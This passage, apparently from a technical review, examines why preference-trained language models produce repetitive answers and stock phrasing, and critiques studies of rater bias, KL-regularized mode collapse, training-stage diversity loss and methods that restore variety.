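The derivation also assumes that what raters find familiar matches the starting policy's probabilities. But preference training usually starts from an SFT model, while the researchers use a base model to measure familiarity. If the two models give high probability to different answers, the bias would pull the SFT model toward the answers most likely under the base model, which could at first make its answers more varied.

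### Evidence for the bias

To estimate α, the researchers used HelpSteer, whose annotators rated correctness and helpfulness separately. They took 6,874 pairs of answers that shared a prompt and a correctness rating, and tested whether the answer with the higher probability under a base model was also rated more helpful. They repeated the test on all 28,283 pairs, adjusting for differences in correctness.

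| Pairs | α with Llama 3.1 405B Base | α with GLM 4.5 Base |
|---|---|---|
| Equal correctness | 0.57 ± 0.07 | 0.65 ± 0.07 |
| All, adjusted for correctness | 0.46 ± 0.05 | 0.49 ± 0.05 |

The figures after ± are standard errors, so all four estimates are far above zero. Among pairs of answers with equal correctness, an answer one standard deviation more probable than the other got the higher helpfulness rating about 59% of the time.

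Zhang, Yu and colleagues also ran a rougher check on other datasets, using 2,500 pairs from each. They counted how often the chosen answer was the more probable one under five base models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. It was more probable in 56% to 62% of pairs from UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2 and Skywork, but in only 52% to 56% of pairs from TL;DR, a set of summaries that people compared for OpenAI. These counts don't control for correctness, and GPT-4 rather than a person chose the answers in UltraFeedback.

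#### Familiarity or quality?

A base model can assign a low probability to an answer for reasons unrelated to originality. Grammatical mistakes lower the probability, and so does straying from the subject, because the model calculates the probability given the prompt. Raters have good reason to mark down both faults, even in a factually correct answer, so pairs matched on correctness can still differ considerably in quality.

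The researchers could have run a stricter test by also matching pairs on HelpSteer's ratings for coherence, complexity and verbosity. If α stayed near 0.6, familiarity would be a more convincing explanation. They could also test this directly by asking people to choose between two equally fluent jokes, one common and one new. Raters might well prefer the new joke, in which case α could be negative for the kind of request where the theory predicts the most harm.

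The effect is also smaller than the formula suggests with a weight of 0.57, because the formula uses the summed log-probability of all the tokens in an answer, while the HelpSteer test used the average per token. For answers of 100 tokens, a weight of 0.57 on the average is equivalent to 0.0057 on the sum. With β = 0.1, the exponent is then 1.06, and an answer that starts at 60% in an example like the bakery names rises to 61% instead of above 99%. Even with β = 0.01, it rises only to about 72%.

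The estimates are therefore good evidence that raters favour text to which base models assign high probability, and weaker evidence that they favour it because it is familiar. They don't show that the preference is strong enough to cause mode collapse in long answers. Very short answers, such as names and one-line jokes, have fewer tokens to average over, so the same per-token preference would reduce their variety more.

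### Asking for several answers at once

The paper's title refers to a method of getting more varied answers from a model without retraining it. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of asking for one joke. The researchers reason that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any request. When the request is for one joke, they argue, that response is a particular joke, but when it is for a distribution, the response is a varied list with probabilities that resemble what the model learned in pretraining.

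They tested the method on models from several companies. They measured diversity as one minus the average cosine similarity between answers, expressed as a percentage. For comparison, they also asked the models for a list without probabilities.

| Task | One answer per request | List | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

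The full method, which adds probabilities to a plain list, roughly doubled diversity for poems and jokes, but the plain list alone accounted for 59% to 89% of the gain. Results were more mixed when people rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). For jokes, a plain list raised the average from 1.83 to 2.93, and adding probabilities raised it only to 3.01. For stories, a plain list made almost no difference (2.76 against 2.74), while the full method reached 3.06.

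In a less favourable independent test, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with asking a model for all the answers it could give to a set of simple questions. It found that the method does about as well as the plain request, if not worse. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 93% of the possibilities when asked plainly and 87% when the prompt also asked for probabilities. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the figures were 92% and 94%.

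Whichever prompt works best, these results show that models can still produce varied answers after preference training, so a model that tells the same joke five times hasn't lost the others. But they give little evidence about why the model favours that joke. The researchers' proof that asking for a distribution can recover variety assumes only that the model has collapsed onto its most likely response, so it would hold equally well if SFT or the optimisation algorithm had caused the collapse and raters had no typicality bias.

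The paper's test of a 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model suggests that raters' preferences explain only part of the loss of diversity. With ordinary requests for poems, diversity was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. The fall during DPO fits the typicality account, but the larger fall came during SFT, before preference training began. SFT doesn't always have this effect. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that it can leave a model with too little or too much diversity compared with the target, depending on the model and the dataset.

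### Overused words

Typicality bias explains the best-known examples of stock phrasing poorly. Chatbots became notorious for using words such as "delve" and "intricate" far more often than people do. A preference for text to which a base model assigns high probability should make unusual words rarer. If raters are responsible for "delve", they must like certain words for some other reason.

Juzek and Ward (2025) tested this in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* by comparing how often two versions of Llama 3.2 3B, the base model and the finished chat model ("Instruct"), used each word. They gave both versions the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 to continue. The chat model used "nuanced" 51 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the base model. It also used "firstly", "reliance" and "underscore" over 2,500% more often than the base model.

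The chat model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and it used 813 of them significantly more often than the human-written abstracts did. The list included 28 of 32 words that other researchers had identified as typical of AI writing. Some of the increases are unreliable because the base model used the word only once or twice. Use of "radar" rose by 2,590%, apparently because a few of the abstracts were about radar and only the chat model kept to the subject.

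This step shows that something after pretraining changed the model's vocabulary. It can't isolate the effect of preference training, because the chat model had also been through SFT. Juzek and Ward consider preference training the most plausible cause, since they know of no evidence that instruction tuning leads to overused words. But a model could easily pick up a word by imitating example answers that contain it, especially if another chatbot wrote them.

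#### Do raters choose these words?

In the second step, Juzek and Ward tested whether people prefer text that contains the overused words. They had the Llama chat model write hundreds of 100-word versions of the same abstracts, then gave each version a score based on how many overused words it contained and how much the use of each had increased. For 30 abstracts, they paired a high-scoring version with a low-scoring one of similar length. They left out any version containing one of the 21 best-known "AI words", including "delve", because readers might recognise and react against them.

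Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South where English is an official or widely used language, because AI companies often hire raters there. About 90% were from Africa. Each participant compared 20 pairs and answered several questions that checked their attention and English. Juzek and Ward excluded 187 participants, mostly for failing the attention checks, which left 4,039 choices. Participants chose the version with more overused words 52.4% of the time.

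If that preference is real, it could matter even though it is small. In the Bradley-Terry formula, it corresponds to a score difference of about 0.10, which would multiply the odds of the wordier style by 2.6 at β = 0.1.

The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers report p < 0.01 from a test that treats all 4,039 choices as independent, although the choices came from about 200 people judging the same 30 pairs. They also fitted a model that accounts for differences between people and between pairs. It estimates the preference at 52.4% with a z-score of 33.2, but that z-score tests whether the preference differs from zero, when it should test whether it differs from 50%. The reported figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the estimate is only 1.5 standard errors above an even split (p ≈ 0.13).

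The results for "nuanced" also fit the theory poorly. Participants chose the high-scoring version only 46.6% of the time when it contained this word, compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. These raters therefore seemed to dislike the word whose use had increased most. Juzek and Ward suggest that it may have stood out, as "delve" does. Their participants may have seen a lot of AI writing by 2025, whereas the raters behind Llama's training data may have had less reason to be tired of the word.

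The explanation would also need a reason for raters to like such words. Juzek and Ward suggest that raters skimming an unfamiliar text may treat certain words as a sign of quality. Age may contribute too, since raters tend to be young and most of the overused words were already becoming more common before chatbots. Some commentators have proposed that the words are common in the raters' varieties of English, but follow-up research hasn't confirmed this.

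Juzek, Ming and Hernandez (2026), in *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts*, extended the search for overused words to six families of models, including OLMo, Mistral and Gemma. They developed a measure of how much of each word's increase is due to preference training, and report that their findings replicate the earlier work. The overused words they found include ordinary ones such as "suggest", "additionally" and "strategy". Such comparisons can show at which stage a word became more common, but finding out whether raters preferred it requires experiments with them.

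### Saying what something is not

Readers also complain about antithesis, in which a text makes a claim by rejecting an alternative, as in "not X but Y" or "X rather than Y". Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, studied its spread in natural language processing (NLP) papers. They focused on "rather than", which rose from 0.13 uses per 1,000 words in 2019 to 0.99 in 2026. When they had GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-6-sol write papers from real titles and abstracts, the first drafts used the phrase about 1.6 to 2.2 times per 1,000 words.

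The researchers examined four preference datasets to find out whether raters reward the habit. They recorded whether each construction appeared in the chosen and rejected answers, then estimated how much its presence changed an answer's odds of being chosen, controlling for length. They report odds ratios, where a figure above 1 means raters favoured answers with the construction.

| Construction | HelpSteer2 (people) | HelpSteer3 (people) | UltraFeedback (GPT-4) | Tülu 3 (GPT-4o) |
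|---|---|---|---|---|
| X rather than Y | 1.37 | 1.24 | 0.99 | 1.09 |
| instead of | 1.23 | 1.31 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| not X but Y | 1.06 | 1.25 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| X, not Y | 1.14 | 1.35 | 1.24 | 0.90 |
| not only X but Y | 1.41 | 1.13 | 1.39 | 1.14 |

Between two otherwise equal answers, an odds ratio of 1.24 would mean that raters chose the one with "rather than" about 55% of the time, and 1.37 would mean about 58%. People favoured this phrase more than the AI raters did. For the plain "not X but Y", the AI raters' preference went the other way. Raters in all four datasets favoured the emphatic "not only X but Y", a category that includes "not just" and "not merely". This is the form closest to "It's not just a bakery, it's a gathering place."

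These differences don't prove that human raters like antithesis more than AI raters do, because the datasets also contain different prompts and answers. They also don't prove that raters liked the phrase itself, because the analysis controls only for length. A careful explanation of two options is likely to contain "rather than", and raters may have liked the explanation.

#### Removing the clause

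Zamaraeva and colleagues ran a more controlled test on reward models. They took 424 sentences containing "rather than" from real papers and had four public reward models score three versions of each: the original, one without the "rather than" clause, and one that replaced it with a clause of the same length but without any contrast. All four models scored the original higher than the shorter version in 76% to 89% of cases.

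Much of this was a preference for extra text, since the replacement clause got 54% to 70% of the original's advantage. But the models still scored the original above the replacement in 67% to 71% of cases. Positive tone doesn't explain the difference, because the three versions had almost the same sentiment and the advantage remained when the researchers held sentiment fixed.

So something in these clauses besides length and tone seems to raise reward model scores. It may be the contrast or the information in the rejected alternative, which the replacement removed. On sentences from 2019 papers, only two of the four reward models scored the original clearly higher than the replacement. All four belong to the same family, so other reward models may behave differently.

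#### Instructions to be honest

Developers may also encourage antithesis by asking for honesty. A model that writes "this is a hypothesis rather than a finding" appears careful about its claims. The researchers could test this because the models that wrote UltraFeedback's answers had received randomly chosen instructions, such as to be helpful or to be honest.

Models told to be honest had 15% higher odds of using "rather than" and 34% higher odds of using "not X but Y" than models told to be helpful, but 32% lower odds of using "not only X but Y". Because the instructions were randomly assigned, this is good evidence that the honesty instruction changed how models wrote. It doesn't show that raters rewarded the change or that training for honesty would have the same effect, and the models date from 2023. Telling models to state a confidence level didn't increase any of these constructions,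 so expressing uncertainty precisely may not have the same side effect.

#### A training stage that didn't add the phrase

In the most direct test of the preference-data explanation, training on preference data that slightly favoured "rather than" didn't make the phrase more common. Zamaraeva and colleagues had three checkpoints of Tülu 3 8B write papers from titles and abstracts. When these came from 2026 papers, the first drafts used "rather than" 0.44 times per 1,000 words after SFT, 0.22 times after DPO and 0.21 times in the final model. When they came from 2019 papers, the rate was below 0.1 at every stage.

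Few of these papers contained the phrase, so the fall after SFT may be chance. The preference in the Tülu 3 data is also weak, and might need stronger optimisation to have a visible effect. Recent Claude models and the two newer GPT models used the phrase in nearly every paper, but their developers haven't published the preference data. The researchers' explanation, that the habit is a side effect of training on comparisons, is therefore a conjecture. They also cite a writer who attributes the related phrase "it's not X, it's Y" to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

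### Why comparing two answers hides repetition

Even a rater who hates stock phrases may have no reason to vote against one, because they don't see the other answers that repeat it. "It's not just a bakery, it's a gathering place" can sound thoughtful in a single answer, but the construction becomes irritating when the same person reads it again in answers about their dishwasher and their spreadsheet.

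The reward model has the same limitation. It scores one answer at a time, so repeating a phrase across answers to different prompts doesn't itself affect the average reward. Suppose raters prefer answers with the "not just" line 55 times in 100, and the starting policy uses it in 5% of answers. With β = 0.1, the rate rises to 28%. Someone who reads 20 answers would then see the line five or six times instead of about once, although every vote behind the change was a reasonable judgment of a single answer.

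In the study of NLP papers, two of the researchers labelled uses of "rather than" without knowing which papers they came from. They found only 11.5% and 8.3% of the uses in 2026 papers annoying, and seldom agreed on which ones. But the average paper contained eight uses, so Zamaraeva and colleagues estimate that 51% of papers would annoy the first reader at least once, and 42% the second. A rater shown one passage at a time would usually find nothing to object to.

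Raters who see a phrase often enough may start to vote against answers that use it, which could be what happened with "nuanced". That would help only if developers kept collecting new comparisons, since a fixed dataset can't reflect raters' irritation with models built later. The correction would also be crude, because a reward model can learn that a phrase makes an answer better or worse, but not that it becomes tiresome only when people see it too often.

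Raters would have to compare groups of answers to record a preference about repetition. They could spot stock phrasing by comparing twenty answers to unrelated prompts from one version of a model with twenty from another, and sameness across samples by reading twenty answers to the same prompt. Even in Community Alignment, where annotators see four deliberately varied answers at once, their task is only to pick the best one.

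## Whether repetition would arise without biased raters

A model could repeat itself even if its raters had no bias toward familiar wording. Preference training multiplies the odds of whichever answer scores higher, even if its lead is small, and this could narrow the model's range of answers. Supervised fine-tuning could also narrow it if the example answers are much alike.

### How an accurate reward can narrow answers

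*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) begins with training that has no penalty for moving away from the starting policy. If 51 raters in 100 prefer answer A to answer B, an accurate reward model scores A very slightly higher. The policy with the highest average reward then gives A every time, even though 49 raters preferred B.

The usual KL penalty softens this effect, but the trained model still matches the raters only in a special case. Suppose 70 people in 100 prefer the bakery name "Juniper's" and 30 prefer "Second Rise", and the starting policy suggests each name half the time. The Bradley-Terry scores differ by ln(70/30), or 0.85, so the exact solution for the trained policy is

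odds of "Juniper's" = (70/30)^(1/β)

At β = 1 the odds are 70 to 30, the same as the raters' split. At β = 0.2 they are (70/30)^5, or about 69 to 1, so the model suggests "Juniper's" 98.6% of the time. Someone who asked ten times would have about an 87% chance of getting the same name every time, even though 30% of raters preferred the other one.

An uneven starting policy also distorts the split. The table shows how often the trained model would suggest "Juniper's" for the same 70-to-30 preference.

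| Starting probability of "Juniper's" | β = 1 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21% | 88.5% |
| 50% | 70% | 98.6% |
| 90% | 95% | 99.8% |

Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the trained model virtually ignores minority preferences. They attribute it to the starting policy, which can be so lopsided that even a perfect reward model at β = 1 doesn't correct it. When they sampled pairs of answers from Llama 2 7B and OPT 1.3B, the starting policy often gave one answer nearly all of the pair's combined probability.

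Answer length may partly explain that finding, as Xiao and colleagues also suspect. The probability of an exact text shrinks with every token, so a short answer can be far more probable than a long one that expresses an equally common opinion. The starting policy may therefore express both opinions quite often, even if it strongly favours one of the two texts.

Sharpening a majority preference is harmful when raters differ only in taste, but it can help when the majority has noticed a real error. If 70 of 100 raters notice that a budget leaves out the rent, a model that points out the omission 98.6% of the time is better than one that does so 70% of the time.

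#### A narrow target

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) make a more general argument in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. Under common settings, they argue, the policy that best satisfies the training objective is itself narrow, so a better optimisation algorithm would only reach it more reliably. For any two answers, the exact solution gives

π*(A|x) / π*(B|x) = π₀(A|x) / π₀(B|x) × exp((r(x, A) − r(x, B)) / β)

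The odds of one answer over another therefore grow exponentially with the difference in their rewards. GX-Chen and colleagues give β = 0.001 as an example of a weak penalty. At that setting, a reward gap of only 0.01 multiplies the odds by e^10, or about 22,000.

If A and B have the same reward, the exponential equals one for any β, so their relative probabilities stay as they were. Equal rewards are common when a program awards one point for any correct answer. Reducing β then can't make a rare correct answer more likely relative to a common one.

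So the optimisation narrows the model's answers only when there is a difference in reward to amplify. If the rewards are equal, it preserves any imbalance that was already there. In practice, a reward model seldom gives two texts exactly the same score, and the difference could reflect a real preference, a bias toward familiar wording or an error in the reward model.

Two other papers make compatible claims about the KL penalty, although they seem to disagree about whether it prevents collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that it does, in the sense that every answer that starts with a probability above zero keeps a probability above zero. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward creates the pressure to collapse, and that the penalty only opposes this pressure. In the example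 above, "Second Rise" keeps a probability of 1.4%, which is consistent with the proof, but someone who wants a choice of names would rarely see it.

### Where in training variety falls

The mathematics describes preference training, so it predicts that variety should fall at that stage. An early study by Robert Kirk (not the Kirk who led PRISM) and colleagues in 2023 broadly supported this prediction. It measured variety among answers to the same prompt and among answers to different prompts. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, RLHF reduced both kinds in models that summarise text but made no meaningful difference in models that follow general instructions. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) cites the same study for the finding that SFT reduces variety less than RLHF does.

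Three studies from 2026 followed newer models through each stage and reached different conclusions.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested 13 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B on 15 tasks, from maths problems to stories. They generated 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning, using the cosine similarity of their embeddings. The "Think" version of OLMo 3 reasons before it answers, while the "Instruct" version answers directly.

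Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, generated ten answers to each of 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and grouped answers with similar wording. The main comparison used Zephyr, a version of Mistral 7B trained with SFT and then DPO. Liu concludes that SFT preserves diversity and DPO reduces it.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told models how often to give each answer, for example A 70% of the time and B 30%. They made 200 separate requests for one answer each and measured the total variation distance between the results and the target, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. A model that always answered A in this example would score 0.30.

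| Model | Measure | Base | SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 Think (Karouzos and colleagues) | variety in meaning, as a share of the base model's | 100% | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| OLMo 3 Instruct (Karouzos and colleagues) | same | 100% | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| Zephyr (Liu) | groups of differently worded answers, out of 10 | 9.28 | 8.63 | 8.01 | same as DPO |
| Tülu 3 8B (Liu) | same | 9.46 | 9.02 | not tested | 9.31 |
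| OLMo 2 (Jang and colleagues) | distance from the requested odds (higher is worse) | 0.236 | 0.321 | 0.411 | 0.442 |

SFT reduced variety, or made sampling less accurate, in every row. In both versions of OLMo 3, the drop from the base model to the SFT checkpoint was larger than the drop during DPO.

The Instruct figures need careful interpretation because its developers started from the Think version's SFT checkpoint, not the base model. That checkpoint had already lost 62% of the base model's variety, and Instruct's own SFT restored some of it. DPO was therefore the first stage of Instruct's own training that reduced variety. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between the two versions to the data. Two reasoning models wrote the answers for Think's SFT, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources. DPO reduced Think's variety only slightly, probably because little remained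 after SFT.

#### Why Liu's result looks different

Liu's conclusion rests mainly on questions for which all ten answers fell into a single group. Of 200 questions, there were none for Zephyr's base model, three (1.5%) after SFT and eight (4%) after DPO. The average number of groups fell by almost the same amount at both stages, which doesn't suggest that DPO destroyed variety that SFT had preserved.

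Liu's better evidence is entropy, which measures the models' uncertainty about each next token. Entropy fell from 1.18 to 1.06 during SFT and to 0.78 during DPO, so by this measure DPO had the larger effect on Zephyr.

The two studies also measure different things. Two answers can share few words and still mean the same thing, and Karouzos and colleagues found that this became more common after training. In story writing, their measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the Think version, while variety in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A measure based on wording could easily miss such a loss. When Liu regrouped one model's answers by meaning, the share of questions whose answers all fell into one group rose from 40% to 79%.

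The length limit on answers also affects how much repetition a test finds. Liu's main tests stopped answers at 40 tokens. When another model, Qwen3 14B, was tested on 50 questions, raising the limit to 200 tokens cut the share of questions whose answers all fell into a single group from 32% to 8%. Short factual answers also leave less room for variety than stories do. This may be why Tülu 3 8B lost almost no variety in Liu's test, while the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 had lost more than half of its variety in poems by the end of SFT in the study of typicality bias.

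*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) found no collapse in "functional diversity" during preference training, and sometimes found an increase. This measure counts answers as different only if they differ in a way that matters for the task. But the model tested, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, had already been through its developers' full training, so, like OLMo 3 Think, it may have had little variety left to lose.

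#### Narrowing without raters

Typicality bias can't directly explain the losses during SFT, because raters don't choose between answers at that stage. Jang and colleagues found a similar pattern in Mistral 7B v0.3, which its developers say was trained with SFT but not RLHF. Its average distance from the requested odds rose from 0.20 in the base model to 0.45 in the instruction-tuned model.

They also varied how much of the SFT update a model received, by subtracting the OLMo 2 base model's weights from those of its SFT checkpoint and adding different proportions of the difference back to the base model. The distance from the requested odds was 0.236 with none of the update, 0.317 with all of it and 0.410 with 125% of it. A version of Qwen2.5 with trillions of extra tokens of ordinary pretraining sampled about as well as its base model, so additional training doesn't seem to have this effect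 in general.

Reinforcement learning can also run without raters. Karouzos and colleagues tested six versions of OLMo 3 that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, with rewards for results such as correct maths or working code. On average, these models kept 93% of the base model's variety. This seems to be only weak evidence against the view that training on rewards always narrows answers, because the models hadn't changed much. They solved 50% to 61% of a set of school maths problems, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the Think version.

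Reinforcement learning could greatly reduce variety when it followed SFT and DPO. On the same maths problems, the Instruct version's final stage removed variety equal to 37% of the base model's. A program checked the answers at that stage, so raters' preference for familiar wording can't have caused the loss there.

Some of this lost variety consisted of wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues found that when they counted only correct answers, 57% to 64% of the loss in maths remained, compared with less than 10% in one coding test. Stories have no wrong answers to remove, but they became better written as they lost variety. An AI judge preferred the Think and Instruct versions' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

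### Tracing a repeated story to its documents

If SFT narrows answers by imitation, it should be possible to find the examples a model imitates. Hamilton and Mimno (2026) tried this in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* They had four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, write 20,000 stories from prompts such as "Write a story." Just over half of the stories featured a lighthouse, and 26.5% had a character called Elias. At least one of 11 recurring words, which also included "Mara", "Elara", "keeper" and "clockmaker", appeared in 88.3% of the stories.

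Of the four models, only OLMo 3 has public training data, so Hamilton and Mimno searched it. Per million words, the name Elias appeared 2.7 times in a collection of contemporary novels, 4 times in the fiction from OLMo 3's pretraining data, 52.7 times in the stories used after pretraining, and 2,428 times in the stories that the four models wrote.

Of the 78,958 stories in the later training data, 3,053 contained one of the 11 words. Most of these were SFT examples, but the words were more concentrated in the later stages. They appeared in 3% of the SFT stories, 8% of the DPO stories and 10.9% of those used for reinforcement learning.

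This is a plausible source for the words, but it doesn't explain why they dominate. A model that copied its training stories in proportion would use one of these words in about 4% of its stories. Hamilton and Mimno suggest that training may steer models away from the copyrighted characters and adult content common in the other stories, leaving lighthouse keepers as a safe choice. They leave that idea to future work.

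The type of prompt may explain part of the gap. People who ask for fan fiction have already chosen the characters, so the training stories written for them are weak evidence of what a model should write when a request is open-ended. A fairer comparison would use only training stories written for open-ended requests, where lighthouses might be much more common.

The higher rate of lighthouses in the DPO data doesn't show that raters like them, because Hamilton and Mimno counted only the chosen answers. The rejected ones might mention lighthouses just as often. The most direct test of whether the 3,053 stories cause the repetition would be to retrain OLMo 3 without them, but no one did this.

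Removing the documents that lead a model to repeat one story might make another story dominant. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) studied 20 models and found that banning overused names in the prompt led the models to overuse new ones. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of attempts. When they told it not to pick 42, it answered 37 in 52% of attempts. Particular documents may therefore determine which answer a model repeats, while something more general makes it repeat an answer at all.

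### Imitating narrow or varied examples

SFT can also increase variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* compares the chance that two answers from a model coincide with the chance that two answers from people do:

R = model's chance of a match / people's chance of a match

An R of 2 means the model effectively has half as many choices as people do. The researchers fine-tuned four small instruction-tuned models on people's answers to three large surveys. Before this fine-tuning, three of the four had typical R values between 1.6 and 2.9, so they gave matching answers too often. With enough survey data, all four had R values close to 1.

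The researchers then used programs people wrote to solve coding problems, and measured similarity instead of exact matches. Before fine-tuning, the models scored between 0.74 and 1.64, so some were more varied than people. Fine-tuning moved the scores toward 1 from both directions.

The study also proves that the model's chance of a match differs from that of the training data's source by at most the square root of the KL divergence between them. If the divergence is 0.01, the chances differ by at most 0.1. A model that imitates its source closely enough must therefore be about as varied as that source.

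In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) found that more SFT examples made stories less varied. This seems to conflict with the survey result, but both follow if more examples bring a model's variety closer to that of its training data. The survey data contained the full range of people's answers, whereas Springer and colleagues attribute the narrowing to instruction data that cover a smaller range of meanings than pretraining data do.

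Springer and colleagues found that in the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, larger base models wrote more varied stories, but larger instruction-tuned models wrote less varied ones. They suggest that larger models fit the narrow training data more closely.

As with sycophancy, raters could still have an indirect influence if a preference-trained chatbot wrote the SFT examples.

### When the candidate answers are alike

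Raters can only choose among the answers they see, and Song similarly notes that training acts only on the answers developers sample. If a model writes both candidates and suggests "Juniper's" with probability p, the two names differ with probability 2p(1 − p). If the model splits evenly between two names, 50 pairs in 100 differ. When p is 98.6%, only about three in 100 differ, and the other 97 give no information about which name people prefer, however carefully the raters work.

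Online training has the same problem. GRPO learns from differences in score within a group of answers, so if all eight answers suggest "Juniper's" and get the same score, the model learns nothing about the alternatives. If the model suggests "Second Rise" 1.4% of the time, that name would appear in only about 11% of groups of eight. A model that settles on a few answers early can therefore keep giving them even if raters would welcome others.

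Community Alignment addresses this problem by giving annotators deliberately varied answers to choose from. This makes it possible to record preferences that ordinary sampling would miss, including those of minorities.

Varied candidate answers don't guarantee that the trained model will give varied answers. If 70 annotators choose one answer and 30 choose another, a single reward model scores the first one higher. A model that initially gives both equally often will give the first 98.6% of the time after training at β = 0.2. To keep both answers, developers would need to use the disagreement in some other way, such as by training on each group's choices separately.

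### Training methods that preserve variety

Researchers have tried to preserve variety at several points in training. These experiments also help test explanations for repetition, because if a suspected cause is real, changing it should change how repetitive the model becomes.

Springer and colleagues put a short description before each pretraining document, listing such things as its topic and the people in it. They then changed SFT to teach the model to write answers that fit a given description, and excluded the descriptions themselves from the training loss. The finished model first writes a description, drawing on the variety it learned in pretraining, and then writes an answer to match.

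Models trained this way could lose as little as a sixth of the diversity that ordinary SFT removed. For stories, a 2.5-billion-parameter model closed about 85% of the diversity gap between ordinary SFT and the base model, and the researchers report that quality matched that of ordinary SFT. This is good evidence that SFT causes much of the narrowing, since the method preserved the ability to answer instructions and protected only the choice of what to write about. The method requires changes to pretraining, so developers can't apply it to an existing model.

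Lanchantin and colleagues introduced Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO) in 2025. As Mozo Quesada and colleagues describe it, DivPO selects preference pairs by rarity as well as quality. An unusual name for the bakery could become the chosen answer if it was good enough, even if the reward model scored a common name slightly higher. This works against a bias toward familiar answers, but it would also offset narrowing from any other cause, so its success wouldn't show which cause was responsible.

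*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* applied a related method called DARLING to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which generally increased both reward and functional diversity. Variety and quality therefore don't always trade off. Variety is useful in a list of bakery names, but the model's answers also became more varied on tasks with a well-specified objective, where the paper considers sameness desirable, as it would be for a budget total.

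#### Matching preferences

Xiao and colleagues changed the objective so that the ideal model would match raters' preferences. They replaced the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, which is higher when a policy spreads its probability over more answers:

average reward − average of log π(y|x)

The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(r), so it reproduces the 70-to-30 split between the two bakery names regardless of the starting policy.

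The pure version failed badly on real text because the bonus encouraged OPT 1.3B to produce meaningless strings of tokens, which vastly outnumber meaningful ones. The model's perplexity, a measure of how improbable each token is on average, rose to 2,344, compared with about 7 under ordinary RLHF. Xiao and colleagues then limited the bonus to answers that were reasonably likely under the starting policy. The table compares this version with ordinary RLHF at the settings used for their main results.

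| Model | Training | Mismatch with the reward model's preferences | Perplexity | Entropy | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | ordinary RLHF | 2.23 | 4.82 | 1.05 | 108 |
| Llama 2 7B | preference matching | 1.57 | 5.64 | 0.79 | 254 |
| OPT 1.3B | ordinary RLHF | 1.16 | 6.81 | 1.85 | 110 |
| OPT 1.3B | preference matching | 0.68 | 7.08 | 1.71 | 229 |

Preference matching reduced the mismatch between the models and the reward model's preferences by 29% and 41%, but entropy, a measure of variety, also fell. The models' answers also became more than twice as long. The experiment supports the claim that the usual objective distorts preferences, but it doesn't show that correcting the distortion makes a model less repetitive.

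#### Equalising good answers

GX-Chen and colleagues kept the KL penalty and adjusted the rewards. Their formula for the relative probability of two answers implies that A and B end up equally likely when

r(x, A) − r(x, B) = β log(π₀(B|x) / π₀(A|x))

Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA) raises the rewards of good but rare answers, though not bad ones, until their target probability matches that of common good answers. Suppose the starting policy suggests "Juniper's" 60% of the time, "The Corner Loaf" 30% and "Second Rise" 10%, and all three names are equally good. With β = 0.1, MARA adds 0.07 to the reward for "The Corner Loaf" and 0.18 to the reward for "Second Rise", which gives each of the three names a target probability of one in three.

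The researchers report that MARA made language models more varied without reducing quality, on tasks with and without checkable answers. It also worked on a model that designs molecules. Because MARA changes neither the raters nor the SFT data, these results are the best evidence here that the objective contributes to sameness. They don't rule out typicality bias, because MARA treats all sufficiently good answers as equal, which would also cancel a slight preference for familiar ones.

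*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, so that rare successes count for more. The model then learns to produce outcomes in proportion to their rewards, and developers no longer need the KL penalty to prevent collapse.

Changing the type of penalty may be less effective. Xiao and colleagues prove that the bias they identified remains under a broad family of alternatives called f-divergences, and GX-Chen and colleagues found that reversing the direction of the KL divergence doesn't reliably produce varied answers. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful, arguing that researchers have overlooked other f-divergences as a way to keep models from losing alternative solutions when they train on problems with checkable answers.
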